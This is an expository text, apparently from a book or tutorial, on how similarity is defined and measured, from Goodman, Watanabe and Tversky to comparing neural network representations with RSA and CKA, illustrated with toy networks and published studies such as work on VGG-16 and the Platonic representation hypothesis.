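In a 1970 essay, which appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things "similar" means little until someone specifies the respect in which they are similar. Any two things share at least one property and no two share all of them, so neither standard separates similar things from dissimilar ones. Counting only the important properties doesn't help much, because importance depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport, a bystander may group suitcases by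 shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination.

Goodman says that similarity, like motion, needs a frame of reference. But once we say in what respect two things are similar, the word "similar" becomes unnecessary. "The two suitcases are similar in being red" just means that both are red.

The same problem affects prediction. Goodman points out that the future will certainly resemble the past in some way, since any new point on a graph lies on some curve through the old points. In the earlier experiment with stars and moons, the network had learned location, and a star in a new place could resemble the old moons in location even though it resembled the old stars in shape.

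### The ugly duckling theorem

Counting all the properties that two things share does not let us avoid choosing a respect in which to compare them, as Satosi Watanabe showed in 1969. The result is called the ugly duckling theorem because, by that count, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

A predicate assigns yes or no to each object in a set. For four objects, such as a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible predicates. For any two of these objects, 4 predicates apply to both, because the other two objects can each be assigned either yes or no (2² = 4). By the same reasoning, 4 predicates apply to neither. Every pair of objects therefore agrees on 8 predicates and differs on the other 8.

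The table lists the shared predicates for two of the pairs.

| Predicate applies to | Red square and blue square | Red square and blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects | Square | Red square or blue circle |
| Three objects | Square or red; square or blue | Square or blue; circle or red |
| All four objects | Square or circle | Square or circle |

With n objects, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates, a count that Goodman also gives.

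The simplicity of a property's description depends on which words we start with, so a simpler description doesn't show that "square" is a real property and "red square or blue circle" is an artificial one. Call an object "matched" if it is a red square or a blue circle. Someone who started with "square" and "matched" would have to define "red" as "a matched square or an unmatched circle". A network might even need the matched property, which is an XOR-type feature like those in the earlier experiments.

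The theorem allows some groupings to be better than others, but it implies that a preference for one grouping has to come from giving some properties more weight than others. A trained network does give properties unequal weight. In network B, whose activation is (s, 3c), a difference in colour counts three times as much as a difference in shape. Similarity between activations is therefore not empty in Goodman's sense, but to interpret it we need to know how much weight the layer gives each property.

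### Tversky's weighted features

The psychologist Amos Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, put weights into a formula. If A and B are the sets of features of objects a and b, their similarity is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

The first term measures the features that a and b share, the second those that only a has, and the third those that only b has. The function f gives more weight to more prominent features, and θ, α and β set the importance of each term. Tversky derived this formula from assumptions about how people rank similarities, for example that adding a shared feature or removing an unshared one makes two objects more similar.

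Suppose the features of a capital letter are its strokes, each with a weight of 1. E has four strokes, and F has all of them except the bottom bar. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of F to E is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the similarity of E to F is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. Tversky found such asymmetries in people's judgements. For example, people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. Distance in activation space can't reproduce this asymmetry, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions.

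Changing the weights in the formula can also change the ranking. If shape has a weight of 3 and colour a weight of 1, and only shared features count, a red square is more similar to a blue square than to a red circle. Swapping the weights reverses this.

But the formula needs a list of features as input. Tversky says that people select a few relevant features from everything they know about an object before they compare it. He adds that any experimental test of the model also tests the researcher's choice of features. *On the similarity of features* argues that we identify features by judging similarity, so features can't be defined independently of similarity.

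### How comparison selects the respects

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, accept that similarity has to be judged in particular respects, but argue that the act of comparing things selects those respects systematically rather than arbitrarily.

In an experiment by Tversky, people chose the country most similar to Austria from a list of three. The lists differed in only one country.

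| Third country on the list | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% |

Poland and Hungary were communist at the time, so the first list made political systems stand out, and people matched Austria with Sweden. The list with Norway made geography stand out, and people matched Austria with Hungary.

Medin and colleagues also showed 24 students drawings that could be interpreted in two ways, such as a shape that could be seen as having three or four prongs. Students saw each drawing next to a clear example of one interpretation and listed what the two pictures had in common and how they differed. Their descriptions fitted the clear example an average of 15.75 times per drawing and the other interpretation 4.86 times. The features students listed for an ambiguous drawing therefore depended on what they compared it with.

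They add that Goodman's analysis leaves out how people combine many properties into one judgement. Such a judgement is useful because it suggests that two things may share further properties that nobody has checked.

This is a good reply for people, but it applies only partly to networks. An ordinary image network computes each image's activation separately, so the second image can't change how the network represents the first. The weights and the researcher's measure of similarity determine the respects in which two images count as similar. A language model that receives both items in one prompt could represent one differently because of the other, as the students did.

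Networks also get their dimensions differently from psychological models. Otsuka (2024) notes in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* that psychologists have to decide which properties count before they can measure similarity. A network's dimensions come from training and usually have no specific meaning.

### Why a similarity matrix doesn't name its features

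A similarity matrix K contains the similarity of every pair of inputs. If each row of a table H is the activation for one input, a common choice is

K = HHᵀ

where Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped. Each entry of K is the sum of the products of two activations' matching numbers. Suppose a layer encodes shape and colour equally strongly, as (s, c). The table shows its activations before and after a rotation by 45 degrees.

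| Input | Original activation | Rotated activation |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Blue square | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Red circle | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

Both sets of activations have the same similarity matrix:

| | Red square | Blue square | Red circle | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Blue square | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
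| Red circle | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the original activations, the first number represents shape and the second represents colour. After the rotation, the first number separates blue squares from red circles and is zero for everything else. Both sets of activations give the same similarity matrix.

This holds for every rotation. A rotation matrix R satisfies RRᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix, so

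(HR)(HR)ᵀ = HRRᵀHᵀ = HHᵀ

Conversely, if two sets of activations have the same number of dimensions and the same K, one is a rotation or mirror image of the other. The matrix therefore determines the arrangement of the points but not the axes.

### What can fix the axes

Choosing axes requires an assumption about the features. Principal component analysis assumes that they are uncorrelated and lie at right angles, and it ranks them by variance. For the activation (s, 3c), it correctly finds colour and then shape. For (s, c), every direction has the same variance, so it cannot distinguish the shape and colour axes from rotated ones.

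Another option is to forbid negative numbers, so that a property is either absent or present to some degree. We can describe each object by four numbers, for square, circle, red and blue, so a red square is (1, 0, 1, 0). Each object has a similarity of 2 with itself, 1 with each of the two objects that share its shape or colour, and 0 with the object that shares neither.

In this case the similarities do determine the properties. A red square and a blue circle have a similarity of 0, so they share no properties. Any shared property would make their similarity positive, with no negative numbers to cancel it. The same is true of a blue square and a red circle. A property can therefore apply to at most two objects, and the only possible pairs are the two squares, the two circles, the two red objects and the two blue objects. The other similarities then determine the strengths of the properties,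 apart from trivial changes such as splitting "red" into two copies.

The proof depends on the zeros, and a variation on one of Goodman's examples shows what can happen without them. Each disc below has two colours.

| Disc | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red and blue | Red and blue |
| 2 | Blue and yellow | Red and yellow |
| 3 | Yellow and red | Red and green |

In both sets, every pair of discs shares exactly one colour, so the similarity matrices are identical. But all the discs in the second set share red, while no colour appears on every disc in the first. Neither description uses negative numbers, and both give each disc two colours, so requiring non-negativity and sparsity doesn't distinguish them. A method that minimises the number of properties would return the first description, which has three colours instead of four, even if the discs came from the second set.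 Adding a plain red disc would distinguish the sets, because it would resemble two discs in the first and all three in the second.

The sparsity assumption is that each object has only a few of the possible properties. This is plausible for everyday objects, but it can also favour combinations of features over individual features, as in the earlier example with latents for red squares and blue circles.

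### Odd-one-out choices

Psychologists have used non-negativity and sparsity to infer the features behind people's judgements. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes a task in which people see photographs of three objects and choose the one least similar to the other two. Whether people pair two objects can depend on the third. They might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if the third object is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

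The resulting collection contains 4.7 million judgements of 1,854 objects by 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). The judgements cover less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets of objects.

To find dimensions, researchers give each object i a list of non-negative weights yᵢ and adjust the weights until they predict the choices. The predicted probability that people will pair objects i and j and leave out k is

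P(i, j) = exp(yᵢ · yⱼ) / [exp(yᵢ · yⱼ) + exp(yᵢ · yₖ) + exp(yⱼ · yₖ)]

For a red square, a blue square and a blue circle, the four-number descriptions above give similarities of 1 for the two squares, 1 for the two blue objects and 0 for the red square and the blue circle. The model predicts that people will pair the squares 42 percent of the time, the blue objects 42 percent and the red square with the blue circle 16 percent. Adding the same amount to all three similarities doesn't change these predictions, so the choices contain less information than a full similarity matrix.

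People also disagree with each other. Based on how much they agree, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates that even an ideal model could predict only about 68 percent of individual choices, compared with a third by guessing.

### Comparing people with an image network

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) applied the same analysis to people and to VGG-16, an image classifier. VGG-16 can't answer questions, so they simulated its choices. They used the activations from its second-to-last layer to find the most similar pair of images in each triplet, and counted the third image as the odd one out.

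They started with 150 dimensions and removed those that mattered for almost no objects. They repeated the analysis with 32 random seeds and kept the most reproducible result.

| | People | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,854 | 24,102 |
| Choices | 4.7 million | 20 million |
| Dimensions found | 68 | 70 |
| Variance in similarity explained | 82.9% | 84.0% |
| Dimensions too unclear to classify | 7.4% | 8.6% |

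The similar number of dimensions is weak evidence of similar features, since the number depends partly on the rule for removing dimensions. The dimensions differed more in content. Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, classified each as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food-related"), mixed or unclear. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while VGG-16 had many more visual and mixed ones. Four other networks showed the same tendency. The tendency was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from images and their captions.

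A single similarity score would have hidden many of the differences between people and VGG-16. Their similarity matrices had a moderate correlation of 0.55, and the best-matched pairs of dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80. But even well-matched dimensions could stand for different things. For example, people's animal dimension was consistently high for animals, while the closest VGG-16 dimension was very low for some animals and high for some cages and mesh.

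Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time from each fitted model and recorded how much the predicted choices changed. Removing semantic dimensions changed the predictions most for people, while removing visual and mixed dimensions changed them most for VGG-16. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions. So two systems can agree about which things are alike without relying on the same features.

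They then tested the dimensions on altered images. A linear regression from VGG-16's activations to the 70 dimensions explained at least 75 percent of the variance in each, so they could use it to predict the dimensions of a new image. The researchers changed a toilet from white to black, made some bottles more curved, and replaced the background behind a manhole. The predicted dimensions mostly rose or fell as their labels suggested. This is better evidence than the labels alone, because the rest of each picture stayed the same, but the paper shows only a few examples.

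These results don't establish that VGG-16 classifies photographs mainly by visual features. VGG-16's task is to name objects, and the researchers calculated the odd-one-out choices themselves, using a method that gives more weight to features that produce large differences in activation. Such features need not matter more to the output, as the experiments on easy and hard features showed. Removing a dimension from the fitted model also doesn't change VGG-16, so it doesn't test which features VGG-16 uses to classify photographs.

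### Models that make the choice themselves

A chatbot can do the odd-one-out task directly. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2024) collected choices from ChatGPT-3.5, a language model, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. Both are now several generations old. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the study analysed 4.7 million judgements of the same 1,854 objects and found 66 dimensions for each group. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, including semantic ones such as "animal-related" and visual ones such as "fine-grained pattern". They also aligned with people's dimensions and with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories. Xinhua (2025), the Chinese state news agency, reports that models trained on both images and text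 agreed more closely with people's choices.

Here the choices are the model's actual outputs, so the dimensions describe how it behaves on this task. But the dimensions are the researchers' summary of those choices, and the model may compute the choices differently. It may also use other features in other tasks.

The labels on such dimensions are also uncertain. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) had people classify 1,059 dimensions from image networks as semantic, visual, both or neither. Three recent multimodal models described the same grids of images, and labels based on these descriptions agreed with the human majority for only 52 percent of dimensions. Some dimensions are hard to classify in principle. For example, most raters called one dimension visual, and one of the models described its images as round objects like dials or wheels, often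 metallic or antique. Such objects are similar in use as well as in shape and material.

### What similarity can establish

Similarity data do show which groupings are present in a layer. From K we can calculate the squared distance between any two activations:

distance² = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

In network B, two squares of different colours are 6 apart, so the layer doesn't represent only shape. If it did, the distance between them would be 0.

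In network A, whose activation is (s, 0), that distance is 0. The layer gives red and blue squares the same activation, and likewise red and blue circles, so it doesn't encode colour, and nothing that depends only on this layer can use colour. Here similarity alone is enough to show that a feature isn't used, but only because the distance is exactly 0. A small difference may still control the output, and trained networks rarely give two different photographs exactly the same activation.

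Researchers can also use K to test a feature they have already named. In the matrix for (s, c), adding the columns for the two squares gives (2, 2, −2, −2), which is positive for squares and negative for circles. Adding the columns for the two red objects separates them from the others by colour in the same way. No weighted sum of the columns gives the matched property, so a linear probe couldn't read it from this layer, although a non-linear one could. Researchers have to supply the names themselves, because renaming the inputs doesn't change K.

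K can't show whether the network uses a feature that the layer encodes, because K is the same for networks B and C.

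## Comparing the representations of two networks

A similarity matrix describes one layer of one network. Researchers also compare the matrices of two networks, or of a network and a brain, and often take a close match as a sign that the two systems process their inputs similarly. Comparing activations neuron by neuron wouldn't work, because the networks may have different numbers of neurons, and even two networks with the same design, trained from different random weights, usually put the same information in different neurons. But if both networks receive the same inputs, their similarity matrices have the same rows and columns, so researchers can compare them directly.

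### Two scores

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, has three steps:

1. Record both networks' activations for the same set of inputs.
2. In each network, calculate how far apart the activations are for every pair of inputs.
3. List these distances in the same order for both networks, and calculate the correlation between the two lists.

Some researchers use Pearson's correlation, which compares the distances themselves, and others use Spearman's, which compares only their ranks. Hermann and Lampinen measured the dissimilarity of two activations as 1 minus their correlation, rather than as a distance.

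Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to compare neural networks. The linear version first subtracts each neuron's average over all inputs. It then calculates the similarity matrices K = HHᵀ for one network and L = GGᵀ for the other, where H and G are their tables of activations, and combines them:

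CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√(Σ Kᵢⱼ²) × √(Σ Lᵢⱼ²))

The sums run over all pairs of inputs. If we treat each matrix as one long list of numbers, this is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator can also be calculated from pairs of neurons instead of pairs of inputs. For a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other, we multiply their values on each input, add the products over all inputs, and square the total. The sum of these squares over all such pairs is Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, so neurons whose values vary a lot count most.

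### What the scores ignore

The table compares the two scores to canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that finds weighted sums of neurons in one network that correlate with weighted sums in the other. RSA here uses ordinary distances.

| Change to one network's activations | RSA | Linear CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons, or rotating or mirroring the activation space | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
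| Multiplying all neurons by the same number | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Multiplying a single neuron by 3 | Score can change | Score can change | Ignores it |

The next layer's weights can undo any of these changes, which seems to favour CCA. Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons against using a score that ignores all invertible linear changes. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, such a score generally gives the same result whatever the activations are. How much the activations vary along different directions also seems to carry information, because networks trained from different random weights develop similar largest principal components. In their tests, CKA could match the corresponding layers of such networks, while earlier scores failed.

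However, both RSA and CKA depend on how strongly each feature varies. Earlier experiments showed that this can differ greatly between features that matter equally to the output.

### Networks A, B and C

Of the three small networks from the first section, A has the activation (s, 0), while B and C both have (s, 3c). A and B output the shape, and C outputs the colour. Although B and C have different outputs, the similarity of two inputs in both networks is the product of their shapes plus nine times the product of their colours.

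| Pair of inputs | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Same shape, different colour | 1 | −8 | −8 |
| Same colour, different shape | −1 | 8 | 8 |
| Different shape and colour | −1 | −10 | −10 |

Network B always gives two squares the same answer, but a red square and a blue square have a score of −8 in its similarity matrix. A red square and a red circle have a score of +8, though B gives them different answers.

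To compare A and B, we multiply the matching entries of their matrices and add the products. Each row gives 10 − 8 − 8 + 10 = 4, so the four rows give 16. Dividing 16 by the product of the two matrices' sizes, 4 and 36.2, gives a CKA of 0.110. The next table adds a fourth network, with activation (c, 0), which encodes and outputs only colour.

| Networks | Same answers? | CKA | RSA (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
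| B and C | No | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | Yes | 0.110 | −0.441 |
| B and the colour-only network | No | 0.994 | 0.998 |

With Spearman's correlation, RSA gives 0 for A and B, which is no more helpful.

*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA, like CKA, depends only on the two similarity matrices, so no adjustment to the last step of either method could distinguish B from C.

### Every way to solve a linear task

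Braun and colleagues worked out how general this problem is in two-layer linear networks. They divide directions in the input space into three groups. Relevant directions vary in the training data and affect the correct answer. Irrelevant directions vary but don't affect the answer. Unobserved directions never vary in the training data. In our example, shape is relevant and colour is irrelevant. If every object had the same size, size would be unobserved.

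In any network that solves the task perfectly, the hidden activation has the form

h = Q × (relevant part) + Γ₁ × (irrelevant part) + Γ₂ × (unobserved part)

Q can be any matrix that keeps the relevant directions distinguishable. Γ₂ can be any matrix, and so can Γ₁, as long as the readout has enough spare dimensions to cancel the irrelevant part. These choices allow almost any similarity matrix. Braun and colleagues then ask what happens if the network must also minimize some quantity.

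| Type of solution | What it minimises | What can enter the hidden layer | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Only the error | All three parts | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Also the size of the overall map, W₂W₁ | All three parts, if the readout cancels the last two | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Also the size of the hidden activations and readout weights | The relevant and unobserved parts | Determined by the data |
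| Minimum weight-norm | Also the size of both sets of weights | Only the relevant part | Determined by the data |

They call representations "task-agnostic" in the first two cases and "task-specific" in the last two. Networks A and B are both least-squares solutions because they have the same overall map, but only A is a minimum weight-norm solution. A's squared weights add up to 2, while B's add up to 11 because of its weight of 3 on colour.

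The last two types generally have different matrices. In a task where networks learned each item's place in a hierarchy, the minimum representation-norm matrix reflected the hierarchy, while the minimum weight-norm matrix reflected both the hierarchy and similarities between the inputs. Two networks with the same function and task-specific representations can therefore get an imperfect RSA score.

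In simulations, Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random among perfect solutions. When either network in a comparison was task-agnostic, the RSA score rose and fell unpredictably, even if both networks computed the same function. They also tested linear predictivity, which measures how well a linear regression predicts one network's activations from another's. This score depended more on the type of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function. Task-agnostic networks predicted others well because they retained more of the input.

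### Noise in the inputs and in the weights

Real networks and brains often have representations that reflect the task, which is puzzling because so many solutions are available. Whether robustness to noise explains this depends on where the noise is.

Noise ξ in the input changes the output by W₂W₁ξ. This depends only on the overall map, which is the same for A and B. If noise disturbs the colour, B's second hidden number changes, but the readout doesn't use it. Robustness to input noise therefore selects least-squares solutions, which include task-agnostic ones. Good performance on new data doesn't rule out task-agnostic solutions either, because it too depends only on the overall map.

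Noise in the weights has a different effect. If the readout weights change by Ξ₂ and the input weights by Ξ₁, the output changes by

Ξ₂h + W₂Ξ₁x + Ξ₂Ξ₁x

The first term grows with the hidden activations, the second grows with the readout weights, and the third has the same expected size for every solution. The best protection is therefore to keep the activations and readout weights jointly small, which defines a minimum representation-norm solution. Encoding an irrelevant feature makes the activations larger without improving the answer.

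For example, suppose we add noise with variance σ² to each readout weight. Network A's expected squared error is σ², because only the first hidden number is ever nonzero. Network B's is σ² × (1 + 9) = 10σ², because noise on the second weight makes the answer depend on colour.

### Nonlinear networks

Nobody has fully described the solutions available to nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues built examples. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any image in the training set.

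Braun and colleagues also made changes that preserve every output exactly. They added neurons with outgoing weights of zero, duplicated neurons and halved the outgoing weights of both copies, or multiplied a neuron's incoming weights by a number and divided its outgoing weights by the same number. These changes were enough to make the similarity matrix task-agnostic. As the linear theory predicts, noise in the weights raised the test error of the altered networks faster than that of the original. Duplicating neurons did less harm than the other changes because the noise in the copies partly averages out. Noise in the inputs harmed the altered networks more than the original only when their weights had been changed in unobserved directions.

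Ordinary training would not produce two elephants. The original digit network, which started from small random weights, had a task-specific matrix. The theorems don't establish how often training produces networks as different as A and B.

### Which trained networks look alike

Hermann and Lampinen used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare networks they had trained on images from their Trifeature dataset. Networks trained to report the same feature were much more alike than networks trained to report different ones, so RSA scores partly reflected the task. But a score could not be interpreted on its own. Average similarity was 0.41 between two networks trained on texture, 0.62 between two trained on shape, and also 0.62 between two untrained networks. A trained network was more similar to an untrained one than to one trained on a different feature.

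They also trained networks on binary digits to report an easy feature, a hard one, or both. Networks that reported both had representations very similar to those of networks that relied on the easy feature alone. Network B's activation, (s, 3c), shows how this can happen. If two readouts used it to report shape and colour, the network would report both perfectly, but its CKA would be 0.994 with a colour-only network and only 0.110 with a shape-only one.

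In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues extended the comparison to networks that each computed two features of varying difficulty. Two networks that computed the same two hard features looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Replacing distances with cosine similarity, which ignores the length of each activation, produced a similar pattern.

The two ways of computing XOR described earlier reproduce this result. One network has the hidden activation (X or Y, X and Y), and the other has (only X, only Y). If all four inputs are equally common, we can compare both with a network that just copies the two digits, (X, Y).

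| Networks | CKA |
|---|---|
| First XOR design and second XOR design | 0.20 |
| First XOR design and copying network | 0.63 |
| Second XOR design and copying network | 0.63 |

The two networks that always give the same answer have the lowest score. The copying network resembles both because it keeps all the information about X and Y.

Neuroscientists often treat the similarity between two people's brains as the most that any model could achieve, and attribute the remaining difference to noise. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may come from features that both brains compute in incompatible ways. A model could then match one brain as well as another brain does and still lack the hard features that both brains compute.

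### Similar inputs, similar matrices

Two networks' representations can also look similar because the networks received the same images. Photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in the first layers of almost any network, including one with random weights.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with the first layer of ResNet-18 and 20 small photographs. They made two random networks by adding strong noise to every weight of a trained one. They compared this pair with a trained network and a version of it given further training on similar images. To correct the scores, they subtracted the part of each similarity matrix that the similarity of the inputs could explain:

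corrected K = K − αK₀

Here K₀ is the similarity matrix of the raw images, and α is the number that makes the remainder as small as possible.

| Pair of networks | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Two random networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Trained network and its further-trained version | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Before the correction, the random networks looked more alike than the trained ones.

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked whether 50 networks trained on small photographs resembled an ImageNet network more than random networks resembled each other. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, none of the 50 did according to ordinary CKA when the comparison used one kind of random network, and 28 percent did when it used another. According to corrected CKA, all of them did in both cases. In the last four blocks, no more than 4 percent did on either score. These low rates may be accurate,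 since the later layers of networks trained on different images may have little in common.

The correction removes any similarity between representations that tracks similarity between the inputs, whether or not the network uses it. If the inputs to networks A and B are (s, c), the corrected matrix for A reflects only shape, and the one for B only colour. Their CKA falls from 0.110 to 0, although both networks output the shape. The CKA between B and C is still 1.

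### Symmetries in the stimuli

Network B differs from network A because B encodes something irrelevant. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that two networks' similarity matrices can differ even when both networks encode only the relevant variable.

Their simplest network encodes an angle with four neurons whose preferred angles are 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the difference between the stimulus angle and its preferred angle, or zero if the cosine is negative. The first neuron's preferred angle, φ, is arbitrary. For any φ, a linear readout that takes φ into account can recover the stimulus perfectly.

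If φ is 0, stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees each activate a different single neuron, so the similarity of any two is 0. If φ is 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons at 0.71, and neighbouring stimuli share one of them, so their similarity is 0.5. For φ between 0 and 90 degrees, the similarity of neighbouring stimuli is sin φ × cos φ. The CKA between the 0 and 45 degree versions, calculated from these four stimuli, is 0.82.

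Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that shifting φ, or making any similar change that a symmetry of the stimuli allows, leaves the similarity matrix unchanged only if the change rotates or reflects the activation space. Shifting φ in the four-neuron network does neither, because the neurons can't have negative activations.

They found the same effect in 1,000 networks trained to reproduce 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. The networks ended up with different values of φ, and the further apart two networks' values were, the lower their CKA (a correlation of −0.91). φ had no clear relation to how well a network reproduced the images.

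The effect can be small with more neurons. If 16 neurons each respond to half the circle, the similarity of two stimuli 90 degrees apart varies by about 0.025, compared with 0.5 for four neurons. But the effect persists if each neuron responds to a narrower range, and training sometimes reduces the number of distinct neurons. In one run, 15 neurons lined up in only four directions. The argument also assumes that the task treats all angles alike. Orientation matters when a network has to tell 6 from 9, and a difference in φ might matter too.

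Homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted numbers, is an extreme example of how two systems can do the same computation with different representations. One computer could run a program on ordinary numbers while another runs it on encrypted ones. Encryption hides which values are alike, so we should expect representational similarity analysis and CKA to find almost no similarity between the two. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues suggest that practical constraints, such as the slowness of encrypted calculations, may lead real systems to use simpler and more similar representations.

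### What a high score supports

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that if linear CKA is nearly perfect, rotating and rescaling one network's activations almost reproduces the other's. A linear probe that reads a feature from one network then has a counterpart for the other, so a nearly perfect score is good evidence that two networks encode the same features on the inputs tested. This is true of B and C.

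However, the score has to be very close to 1. Network B has a CKA of 0.994 with the colour-only network, which doesn't encode shape. Two networks can therefore have a score that researchers would normally call excellent even when one doesn't encode the only feature the other uses.

Lampinen and colleagues also partly defend the comparison. A network that outputs both an easy and a hard feature resembles one that outputs only the easy feature because both compute the easy feature. The mistake is to conclude that the rest of their computation also matches.

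Yamins and Nayebi's main, more ambitious argument is that a hard task has few solutions, so networks that solve it without waste have to be alike. They distinguish two kinds of match between layers. In a weak match, a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activations into the other's. In a strong match, each neuron corresponds to a single neuron in the other network, and their activations differ only in scale.

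Their first theorem is that a weak match in two adjacent layers forces a strong match between the neurons that the task uses. The most common type of neuron outputs zero until its input becomes positive, so its response has a kink at zero. A linear map can't remove a kink, so the kinks in one network must line up with those in the other. If every network of this design must use at least m of a layer's d neurons to solve the task, the share of neurons that match is at least m/d. For example, if the task needs 80 of a layer's 100 neurons, at least 80 percent of the layer's neurons match.

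A second theorem assumes a match only in the final layer. If the networks are minimal, which roughly means that no neuron duplicates what others do, their earlier layers also match, apart from rare exceptions. The two XOR designs show why the task has to be demanding. They give the same outputs on the four possible inputs, but a task that also specified the outputs for values between 0 and 1 could rule out one of them.

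Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that the theorems don't justify using raw RSA and CKA scores. They split a similarity matrix into a core that the task determines and a part that is irrelevant to the task, and accept that the irrelevant part can dominate completely. In network B, the core is the similarity in shape, and the irrelevant part is nine times the similarity in colour. They propose ways to remove the irrelevant part, but it can't be identified from the matrix alone, because network C has the same matrix and there the colour part is the core and the shape part is irrelevant.

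It is also unclear whether real networks are minimal. Yamins and Nayebi call this a key question for future work, along with whether training leads to the rare exceptions. Large networks usually have many more neurons than their training task needs, so exact minimality is doubtful. There is some evidence of a weaker tendency, because image networks trained from different random weights come close to a weak match before each nonlinear step, match less closely after it, and come close again at the next layer.

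Yamins and Nayebi also discuss a 2024 study by Bo and others in which RSA and CKA agreed with measures of behaviour better than linear regression did. Many of the networks in that study had random weights and performed badly, so RSA and CKA may mostly have separated good networks from bad ones. That would be useful, but much easier than telling which features two good networks use.

### Do large models converge?

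In 2024, Huh and others proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even when the models are trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. If it is true, the differences between networks like A and B might matter less and less in practice.

The original evidence depended on the choice of score. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the trend appeared in a measure of shared nearest neighbours, but Huh and others themselves reported only a very weak trend with CKA, even among models trained on the same kind of data. The nearest-neighbour measure finds the k inputs closest to each input in each network and calculates the fraction that the two networks share.

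In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways in which larger models can look more alike by chance. The first is width. For unrelated activations with d numbers each, measured on n inputs, the expected CKA grows roughly in proportion to d/n, so wider layers score higher on the same inputs. The expected share of common neighbours does not depend on width. For k neighbours it is k/(n − 1), or 1 percent for 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs.

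The second is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers each give 2,304, so the deeper pair is likely to get a higher score even if the two models have nothing in common.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model so that they no longer match those of the other, recalculate the score, and repeat many times. They set the original score to zero unless it exceeds a threshold that shuffled data rarely reach, and rescale scores above the threshold so that a perfect match is still 1. When they report the highest score from many layer comparisons, they also take the highest score from each round of shuffling.

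After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for CKA and other measures that use all the distances. Agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours remained, even between image models and language models, but agreement about the distances to those neighbours did not. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the interpretation is still open, because the measures also differ in what they compare, not only in whether they use near or distant inputs.

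Shuffling doesn't correct for similarity among the inputs. Two image networks with random weights would probably still pass a shuffling test, since both keep similar photographs close together. Input similarity can't easily explain the agreement between image and language models, whose inputs have no pixels in common, so that agreement is the stronger evidence for convergence.

Two models may use different features even if every input has the same nearest neighbours in both. In networks B and C, the nearest neighbour of a red square is a red circle, but only C gives the two inputs the same answer. In network A, the nearest neighbour of a red square is a blue square, although A and B always give the same answers.

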